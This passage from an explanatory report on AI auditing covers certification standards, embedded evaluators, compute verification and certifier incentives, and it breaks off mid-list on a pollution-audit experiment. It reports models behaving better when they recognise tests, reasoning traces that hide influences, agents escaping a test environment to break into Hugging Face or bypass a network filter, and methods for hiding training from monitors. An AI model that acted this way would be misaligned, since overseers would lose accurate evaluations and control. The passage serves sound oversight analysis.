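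The paper estimates, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Audits at the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. These sums are small for a frontier developer, but even an AAL-1 audit could use up a year's premium on the $50 million policy in the earlier example.

When the paper appeared in January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level reached in practice. The paper projected that AAL-2 could become feasible by mid-2026 if developers and auditors agreed on methods and on ways to protect trade secrets. It projected that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

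### Certifying the management or the product

AI companies can now be certified against standards that examine different things. One of these, ISO/IEC 42001, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks, for example, whether the company has assigned responsibility for AI risks, assesses them regularly and corrects the problems it finds. Certificates for ISO management standards usually last three years, with a smaller audit each year.

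AIUC launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025. AI agents carry out tasks on their own, such as answering customers and issuing refunds. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than fifty requirements in six areas, covering risks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read. Auditors visit once a year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the standard requires third parties to test at least every three months for outputs such as high-risk advice, bias and deception.

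A bank buying a customer-service agent would learn from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that the seller has a working process for managing AI risks, but not whether the agent can be tricked into revealing account details. AIUC-1 comes closer to establishing that, but Zeltser points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller chooses which agent to submit and which tools and data it has. The bank may be buying a different configuration. He also warns that documents alone can satisfy requirements in some areas that depend on judgement. He advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly test results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

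The standards also differ in how auditors are accredited. Accredited bodies issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, whereas AIUC accredits the auditors for its own standard. Schellman, the first firm it accredited, says most organisations complete the process in four to eight weeks, and that AIUC's staff begin by looking for gaps with the applicant. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, they then help the applicant fix those gaps. AIUC therefore helps companies prepare for tests it wrote and runs, and also sells insurance to those that pass. Its founders argue that they would lose money if a certified agent caused losses.

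Neither certificate would settle a claim like the one about the power company. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor doesn't measure what a model can do. AIUC-1 certifies a seller's agent, so a pass gives the buyer little information about how the frontier developer trained the underlying model or how well it protects that model from theft.

### Models that notice the test

The 300 failed break-ins in the example are good evidence only if the model behaved as it would with a real customer. A model that recognises a test may behave better, and more attempts won't help if it does so in all of them.

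Models are fairly good at recognising when they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the human comparison group scored 0.92.

Whether a model recognises a test matters to an auditor only if this changes the model's behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI showing that it does. In one joint study, from September 2025, researchers trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly against its instructions, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that models misbehaved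 less when they believed they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

An auditor can make its tests more realistic, or compare the results with records of how the model behaved in real use. It can also read the model's reasoning trace, the text that many models write while working towards an answer, but these traces often leave out things that influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding hints about the answers to questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 percent of the time when it used one, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

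A clean trace is only weak evidence that a model is safe, although a trace in which the model discusses how to fool the auditor is strong evidence of a problem. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is holding back, and that a model holding back would reveal it in a quarter of its traces. After one clean trace, the auditor should still put the chance at about 16 percent.

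Tests also become too easy. Once a model gets nearly everything right, its score shows only that it can do tasks at least as hard as the hardest one on the test, so an auditor can't use the test to support a claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated its cyber evaluations. Trout and colleagues write that the length of tasks agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a model that can complete two-hour tasks today will complete sixteen-hour tasks in a year. A test whose hardest task takes a human expert sixteen hours would then be nearly useless for showing what the model can't do.

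Testing is even harder when agents work together. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from a model to a system to several agents adds sources of variation in the results. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the outside researchers who investigated had six days on site and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to other AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

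### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers have mostly arrived shortly before a model's release, too late to watch how its behaviour developed during training. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting independent evaluators work inside AI companies. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised on 12 September to do the same and to give evaluators access like an employee's. Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed a voluntary White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

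Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm it already ran a joint business group with. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this choice with an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't do other significant business with the companies they assess.

In October, Anthropic also gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk-assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block METR's reports. It can request removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and details of a model's architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

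Six people may be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares them to the inspectors that regulators station in large banks, but Krell notes that banks get whole teams, which can draw on decades of established practice.

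OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR and three other organisations:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which employees they may speak to and can withhold information for security, commercial or technical reasons. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable.
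- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that it takes no payment and will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed.
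- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, so the company has avoided even the compliance audit that Schwab considers insufficient.

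Employees may also hesitate to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information, and that two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, evaluators who rely on interviews will learn less if staff think speaking openly could get them fired.

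These arrangements fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2, and METR's work at Anthropic is probably the closest to AAL-2. Apollo Research will be at OpenAI long enough for AAL-2 and will see training data and intermediate versions of models, but an AAL-2 auditor should also be able to interview staff across the company. Transluce's visit is about as long as an AAL-1 audit. AAL-3 requires the authority to examine any system the evaluator chooses. None of these evaluators has that authority, so a developer could probably still hide a dangerous model from them.

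## Checking claims about computing power

A developer hiding a dangerous model would still have to train it, and training a model near the frontier takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Those chips fill buildings, draw electricity and are expensive, so an auditor can learn something about their use without seeing the model. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

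### Four claims and the records behind them

A developer may make four kinds of claim about its computing power. Records can confirm part of each claim, but each claim also implies that something else didn't happen.

| Claim | What records can confirm | What the auditor must rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A training run stayed below a legal threshold | The chips, hours and data that the developer assigns to the run | Other work that also improved the model |
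| The developer paused a run | The dates on which a named job stopped and restarted | The same training under another name or on other chips |
| A stated share of compute went to safety work | The chip-hours charged to safety projects | "Safety" hours that mainly made the model more capable |
| No undeclared training run took place | Very little | Any large run on chips the developer owns or rents |

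To rule out a particular use of computing power, an auditor needs a complete list of the developer's chips and an account of how each group of chips was used over time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this job into two parts. The first is checking that the developer described its declared work truthfully and that this work followed the rules. The second is checking that there was no undeclared work, either on chips the auditor knows about or on chips it doesn't.

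A developer that intends to cheat will choose the method least likely to be caught. Suppose an auditor would catch a falsified log 90 percent of the time but a secretly rented cluster only 20 percent of the time. The developer will rent the cluster, so the audit has about a 20 percent chance of catching it, however good the log checks are. Baker and colleagues add that a developer could do half of a forbidden run on known chips and half on hidden ones, so auditors should look for runs well below the forbidden size.

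The claim about safety work is also hard to check because nobody has a clean definition of safety work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents, but it also makes the model more useful. For this reason, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, advise against exempting safety training from compute counts. An auditor would need the developer to say in advance which projects count as safety work, and would also need to know the developer's total compute. Otherwise, a developer could appear to keep a promise to use 20 percent of its compute for safety by leaving a new data centre out of the total.

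### Two estimates of the same run

Auditors can estimate training compute from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Erben and colleagues say it is 20 to 60 percent for language models because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish.

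Auditors can also estimate training compute from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Some models use only part of their network for each token, so for these the auditor counts only the active parameters.

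The result can have legal consequences. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

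Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40 percent utilisation for 60 days, or about 5.18 million seconds. The hardware formula gives:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 5.18 million ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is twice the threshold. But the developer says only 7 million of the 14.4 million chip-hours went into training the model. At 40 percent utilisation, those come to 1.008 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the threshold, while at 39 percent they come to 0.98 × 10²⁵, just below it.

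The verdict also depends on what the chips did in the other 7.4 million hours. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, asks developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions. Suppose the chips spent 4 million hours serving customers, 1.4 million on safety tests, 1 million on failed experiments, and 1 million writing practice problems for the new model. The developer does not have to count the first three, but it must count the practice problems, including any it threw away. Assuming the same utilisation, counting them brings the total to about 1.15 × 10²⁵. If the developer had made the practice problems public, it could have left them out of the count, even though the model would be the same.

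An auditor can check the 7 million hours against the model's size and training data. If the model has 150 billion active parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, the second formula gives 0.99 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which fits the developer's account. If the training logs show 16 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.44 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the auditor should ask where the other 3 million chip-hours came from. If the two estimates agree, that supports the developer's account of this run, but it is not evidence about the hours the developer assigned to other work.

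Small differences between estimates are normal. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the simple formula with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed calculation, a gap of about 6 percent. When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the two methods can differ by as much as a factor of two, enough to account for the whole dispute in the example. The Commission accepts any method if the developer believes its result is accurate to within 30 percent. A certificate should therefore give a range, because in a close case the estimate is not precise enough to support a claim of "below 10²⁵ FLOP".

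Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulation, mainly because it is simple and doesn't require the developer to reveal its model's design or the size of its dataset. Its weakness is that it counts chip-hours without showing what the chips were doing.

### Bills, logs and signed records

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an early and detailed design for compute monitoring. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and the developer would keep enough records to prove which training run had produced each snapshot. Inspectors would follow chips through the supply chain so that nobody could assemble a large hidden stock. Governments haven't built this system, but an auditor can already use some simpler evidence.

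Cloud bills, which are already available, can show how many chips a developer rented, of what type and for how long, while revealing almost nothing about the model. They also come from another company, although that company may own or invest in the developer, or may worry about its own liability. Bills don't show what the chips did, and they don't cover chips that the developer owns or rents from a provider the auditor doesn't know about.

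Logs kept by the developer fill some of these gaps, but the developer can edit them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed records that tie a finished model to the start and end times of its training, the type of chip and a digital fingerprint of the training logs. Fingerprints reveal very little confidential information. A signature makes it hard to rewrite the record after an accident, but it doesn't prove that the record was true when the developer signed it.

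Complete logs are unwieldy for large clusters. Erben and colleagues estimate that in a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour, and they suggest that regulators accept averages instead of a log for every chip. Averages are sensible for routine reporting, but a 2 percent error would hide 288,000 chip-hours in the example.

### Power meters and network taps

The developer's software can't change the readings of a power meter outside the chips, and those readings reveal much less than a copy of the training data would. But the same amount of electricity can power very different amounts of computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that energy use per operation varied by a factor of about 25 across the operations they measured on Nvidia's A100 chips.

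They calculated how much hidden work a perfect meter could fail to rule out, even if the auditor knows that the declared work took place. In the worst case, the declared work keeps the chips busy 42 percent of the time. The developer does it as efficiently as possible, so that the declared and hidden work together use only as much electricity as an honest but wasteful developer might have used for the declared work alone. The hidden work fills the remaining 58 percent of the time and uses a number format that runs twice as fast. It therefore comes to 1.16 times (0.58 × 2) what the chips could have done over the whole period in the declared format.

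That figure is an upper limit, because it assumes that every condition favours the cheat. A schedule designed to match the energy use of honest work still hid at least 0.41 of capacity. If the auditor can also rerun the declared work under the same operating conditions, and the tightest restrictions that the paper considers are in place, the upper limit falls to 0.059 of capacity. If that limit held for the 10,000 chips in the example, the developer could hide up to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 60 days, and might reach 10²⁵ in about 200 days.

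Network taps, which copy some of the data passing between chips, would give the auditor more detail. A large training run spread over many chips produces traffic that an auditor can compare with the declared work. Baker and colleagues think companies could fit taps to existing clusters, but somebody still has to design suitable devices and methods for analysing the data. Taps also pose a greater risk to confidentiality, since the traffic may contain pieces of the model. Baker and colleagues suggest analysing it on a small secured cluster that both sides guard and that can release only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail".

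### Telling training from other work

An auditor with a good electrical sensor may be able to tell what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the signal in five-second stretches. Their software distinguished training, inference (ordinary use of a model) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were new to the software. Training stands out mainly because the chip pauses its heavy calculations to update the model, which briefly lowers its power draw.

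The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways. The software caught at least 99 percent of cases for three of the disguises, even without earlier examples of them. The fourth disguise mixes small updates to part of the model with a lot of ordinary inference, and the software caught only 48 to 88 percent of those cases. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised that to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a developer using them to cheat would need more time or more chips.

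Readings from the chip's own sensors are cheaper because nobody has to install a probe. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used these readings to identify training with an average accuracy of about 98 percent, according to Gargiulo and Kulp, but detected it only 43 percent of the time under the most effective disguise. A developer that controls the software could also replay old readings from permitted work while the chip trains a model, and a better classifier wouldn't solve that problem.

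In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) records a chip's current while it does only the declared work. His monitor then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different, so he doesn't need to predict how someone might disguise other work. On one H200, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours when the chip did only declared work.

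One false alarm in 8.8 hours would mean about 27,000 a day across 10,000 chips, if the rate held and the alarms were unrelated. An auditor would therefore have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once. A more serious weakness is that the developer can corrupt the baseline recordings that set the alarm's threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of these recordings, the monitor stopped catching one kind of hidden training altogether. It still caught training that ran openly and raised no extra alarms on honest work, so a simple test would not have exposed the fault. The auditor therefore has to know, without relying on the monitor, what the chip was doing during the baseline recordings.

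All of this work was done in the laboratory on single chips, whereas a frontier training run links thousands of them. Kimpson used a model with 168 million parameters, and Gargiulo and Kulp used models with 4 to 21 billion.

### Rerunning part of the training

An auditor can test a training log by repeating a random sample of the steps it records. The developer saves copies of the model during training. The auditor starts from one copy, reruns the training on the recorded data and checks whether the result roughly matches the next copy. If 1 percent of the steps in a log are false, rerunning 300 of them gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. In a run of a million steps, that would take 0.03 percent of the original compute.

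The auditor needs the model and its training data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so it would probably have to work on a secured cluster. *OVIG* (2026) explains that training systems built for speed are hard to reproduce bit for bit, so the auditor has to allow small differences in the result, which a developer might exploit. Baker and colleagues add that a developer might fake records of training it never did, and list better tests for such records as an open research problem.

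*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines occasional reruns with quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour during training. Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters and report that it adds little work for the developer. It also lets an auditor check whether particular data went into a run, which could help check a developer's claim to have left out dangerous biology papers.

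Cryptography could in principle remove the need to show the auditor anything confidential. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that every step of a training run used the data and model the developer had committed to in advance. It suggests starting with fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model, because only a small part of the model changes. According to *OVIG*, current proofs take too much computation for routine use on large models.

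Reruns and cryptographic proofs show that the declared run took place as described, but not that it was the only run. An auditor therefore also needs a complete list of chips.

### Hardware attestation

With hardware attestation, chips could also sign statements about the work they do, which would make it much harder for a developer to falsify its logs. Chipmakers including Nvidia already sell or plan chips with some of the necessary security features, and Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have used such features in a small trial of confidential safety tests. Attestation could be the best method for protecting secrets, because the chip can confirm a fact about a model without revealing the model.

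However, people keep breaking the security of these technologies. Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own versions and those of its rival AMD. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws after a chip leaves the factory. Nvidia shipped roughly 4 million chips to data centres in 2023, and replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion.

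*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes an alternative in which a separate security processor sits with the AI chip in a tamper-proof box and destroys its secret keys if anyone breaks in. The processor would keep a running total of operations so that a developer could prove that certain work did not take place, but the proof would cover only chips in such boxes.

Baker and colleagues think that each of these technical methods could eventually give real assurance, but that a determined government could get round them until researchers make substantial progress. A company that fears lawsuits and has thousands of employees is a less formidable opponent, so a certifier might accept evidence that would not satisfy a rival state. For now, Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes the most readily available methods. How well these work depends on how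 many people know about a hidden run and whether any of them will talk.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

Outsiders had good reason to want to check the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026. On 18 August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

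OpenAI announced a wider pause in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had got past a network filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites.

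Outsiders could confirm when the companies made these statements and whether new models went on sale. If outside firms ran the cyber evaluations that Anthropic halted, those firms could say whether the work had stopped. Outsiders had to take the companies' word for almost everything else. The evaluators that the two companies later let in had not yet begun their embedded work. The lack of a new product is weak evidence because developers train models for months before selling them.

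The wording would also have made the announcements hard to audit. "Deployment-focused" training leaves room for research training, and Anthropic decided which environments were higher-risk. In OpenAI's September statement, "with tool-use" might limit only the pause in inference, or also the pauses in training and evaluation. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards, but nobody outside the company can check whether it is confident.

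A power meter would not have been enough to check the claim, because a developer can use the idle chips to serve customers and draw as much electricity as before. Distinguishing training from inference might not have been enough either, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time between updates attempting tasks, which is inference. The experiments by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson tested more conventional kinds of training.

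A checkable announcement of a training pause would name the models and clusters, define "training" and give exact dates. The developer could publish a digital fingerprint of each model when the pause begins. When training resumes, an auditor could confirm that each model still has the same fingerprint and rerun the first few training steps, which would show that the named copy had not changed. To rule out training on a second copy, the auditor would still need to account for the rest of the developer's chips. Rivals have the most to gain from these checks, because a company gives up less by pausing if it believes its competitor has paused too.

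### Why accurate figures don't establish safety

A developer can report its compute truthfully and still release a dangerous model. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe compute thresholds as an "initial filter", because more compute tends to produce a more capable model, which may be more dangerous. They found proposed thresholds for regulation from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, which suggests there is little agreement about how much compute makes a model dangerous.

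Over time, better training methods also let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a model that needed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP one year might need less than 10²⁵ a few years later. Erben and colleagues add that some recent models perform better by using more compute on each answer after training. They therefore recommend using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and updating those thresholds regularly.

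In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer of the smaller model does not have to count the compute used to train the larger one. The smaller model may therefore have many of the larger model's abilities and still fall below the threshold. It may also have lost some of the larger model's safeguards, which can't be detected by counting compute.

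Even an accurate figure for the compute used on safety research does not show that the research worked. One developer might devote 20 percent of its compute to experiments that find nothing useful, while another might devote 5 percent and discover how to stop its models from deceiving their users.

Compute accounting is more useful for finding models that need testing. If the developer in the example could not explain the remaining 7.4 million chip-hours, the auditor would have no proof of wrongdoing, but it would know that the chips had run long enough to train a second model as large as the declared one. It could then ask to see whatever the chips had produced.

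## Choosing, paying and supervising the certifier

An auditor that finds 7.4 million unexplained chip-hours can insist on a clear explanation and risk losing the client, or accept a vague one. The choice will depend partly on who hired the auditor, who pays it and who can replace it next year. The table compares five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who selects the certifier | Who pays | Who sees the findings | Who can dismiss the certifier |
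|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hires a certifier | The developer | The developer | The developer, and anyone the contract allows | The developer |
| Licensed certifiers compete | The developer, from an approved list | The developer | The developer, and the government when it checks the certifier's work | The developer, by switching; the government, by revoking the licence |
| A common fund assigns certifiers | The fund | AI companies, through the fund | The developer, the fund and, if the rules say so, a regulator | The fund |
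| A public body audits | The government | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The government and the developer | The government |
| An insurer chooses the auditor | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer, and others if the law requires disclosure | The insurer |

Payment is only one way a developer can influence its certifier. Transluce takes no money for its work at OpenAI, but OpenAI chose it and can refuse its requests for access. Under the insurance arrangement, a developer still has some indirect choice of auditor, because it can look for an insurer with lenient auditors.

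### The case for competing certifiers

Clark and Hadfield proposed a market of licensed certifiers in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which they have since revised. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies such a market would regulate.

Under their scheme, a government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, get a licence by showing that their methods achieve that outcome. Every company in the industry must hire one of them but can switch to another. The private regulators compete on cost and efficiency. To keep their quality above a minimum, the government continues to check their results and can restrict, suspend or revoke their licences.

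Hadfield and Clark give the example of testing whether a frontier model could help terrorists make biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts would license companies whose tests justify "high confidence" that attackers could not get such help from a model. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and raise the requirement as testing methods improve.

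The argument for this scheme is that the alternatives leave the hardest work to the wrong people. Standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 require a company to assess its risks but leave the technical details to the company. AI companies have the expertise for this, but their managers then decide how much risk the public should bear. Governments have the authority to make that decision, but they struggle to recruit engineers and are poor at inventing technology. A market for licensed testing would give investors a reason to fund better tests, while elected governments would still set the goal. Several countries could also license the same certifier, so that a developer could satisfy them all without a separate audit in each.

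The scheme works best when the government can measure the outcome, as it can with car accidents. It can't measure how much a lax certifier has raised the risk of a biological attack, so the expert group would have to judge the certifiers' methods instead, which would require much of the expertise that governments lack.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that an industry of two or three companies could hardly sustain a competitive market for private regulators, since each regulator needs several clients and a real risk of losing them. Having only a handful of developers also removes one advantage they claim, that a government could supervise five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies. They want governments to make switching easy, but developers could then leave a certifier over its strictness as easily as over its price.

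The threat of losing a licence is also weaker for a certifier with few clients. Suppose each client is worth $1 million in future profit, and a developer will leave if the certifier rejects its false claim. If a certifier with 15 clients passes the claim, it keeps $1 million but risks losing $15 million, so passing the claim is profitable only if the chance of losing the licence is below about 7 percent. For a certifier with three clients, which risks only $3 million, the threshold is about 33 percent. The government would have to catch false certificates five times as often to deter the smaller certifier.

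### Weil's objection and his alternative

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, argued in July 2026 that competition between certifiers would make them lenient. A certifier that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer that shops around will find one that is. A law that protects certified developers from lawsuits would make this worse, because developers would then do whatever earns the certificate and neglect other ways to reduce risk.

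Weil doesn't think licensing solves the problem. To keep certifiers honest, a public body would need the expertise to question their technical judgements and the independence to resist powerful companies. A government with such a body would have much less reason to hand the work to private certifiers.

Supporters of IVOs had already offered some answers to this kind of objection. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes legislation on IVOs, proposes revoking the licences of certifiers that lose their independence from industry. It also predicts a "race to the top", in which developers seek certificates because customers prefer safer products. Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, who works for Fathom, argue in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that private governance can't replace what only a government can do.

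The argument that customers will punish developers with worthless certificates is weak for the most serious risks. A power company may never buy the model that a criminal uses to attack it, so it can't punish the developer by refusing to buy. The case for licensing certifiers is stronger, because a government might need fewer experts to repeat a sample of audits than to write the standards and do every audit itself. Hadfield and Clark add that certifiers would have a reason to expose competitors who win clients by cheating. But a certifier known for doing this might lose developers who don't want their own audits questioned.

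Weil would make developers carry liability insurance and let the insurers assess them. Insurers have a reason to judge risk accurately, because they lose money on claims if they underestimate it and lose customers if they overestimate it. They can hire the same specialists as a certifier would, monitor the developer throughout the policy, and refuse to renew unless the developer fixes a problem. Weil thinks the government would need little AI expertise, since it would only set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay claims.

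Weil accepts that this incentive fails for extreme catastrophes, because an insurer that would go bankrupt anyway has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He therefore wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, with public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. The government would need AI expertise for that oversight, and also to decide how much damage a developer could cause and so how much cover it needs. His proposal reduces the government's task for moderate losses but leaves most of it in place for the catastrophes that cause most concern about frontier AI.

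### Credit ratings and electrical safety

Both sides of this dispute cite credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The companies that issue the debt usually choose and pay the agency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave high grades to many investments that later failed. Weil blames the issuers' power to shop for a favourable grade. Hadfield and Clark emphasise that the agencies were shielded from liability for mistakes and that no government body formally supervised them.

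Two studies suggest that payment did affect credit ratings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. They found that the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued new ones, and that the difference between the two predicted later downgrades. Neither study shows that better supervision would have failed, so Hadfield and Clark may also be right.

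Corporate auditing has had similar trouble. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and it overlooked signs of fraud before Enron collapsed. The United States responded in 2002 by creating a private nonprofit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the country's financial regulator supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Companies continued to choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

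Supporters of private certification often point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark appears on billions of electrical and other products. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers founded it in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity. Weil argues that UL earned its authority while it answered to fire insurers, who had to pay when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might hurt, so they insist on a trustworthy mark.

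That would explain why the same method of payment worked for certifying toasters and failed for rating bonds, and it suggests that frontier AI is closer to bonds. But UL had also built its reputation over many decades. A new certifier has little reputation to lose, so it may be more willing to risk it for a large client.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested whether changing how auditors are chosen and paid makes them more honest. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factories hired their own auditors and paid them about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

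Gujarat already had several of the rules that people now propose for AI certifiers. Audit teams had to be reapproved every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. These rules had not made the reports reliable. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely read them, so auditors risked little by filing false ones.

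The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the plants had to accept them.
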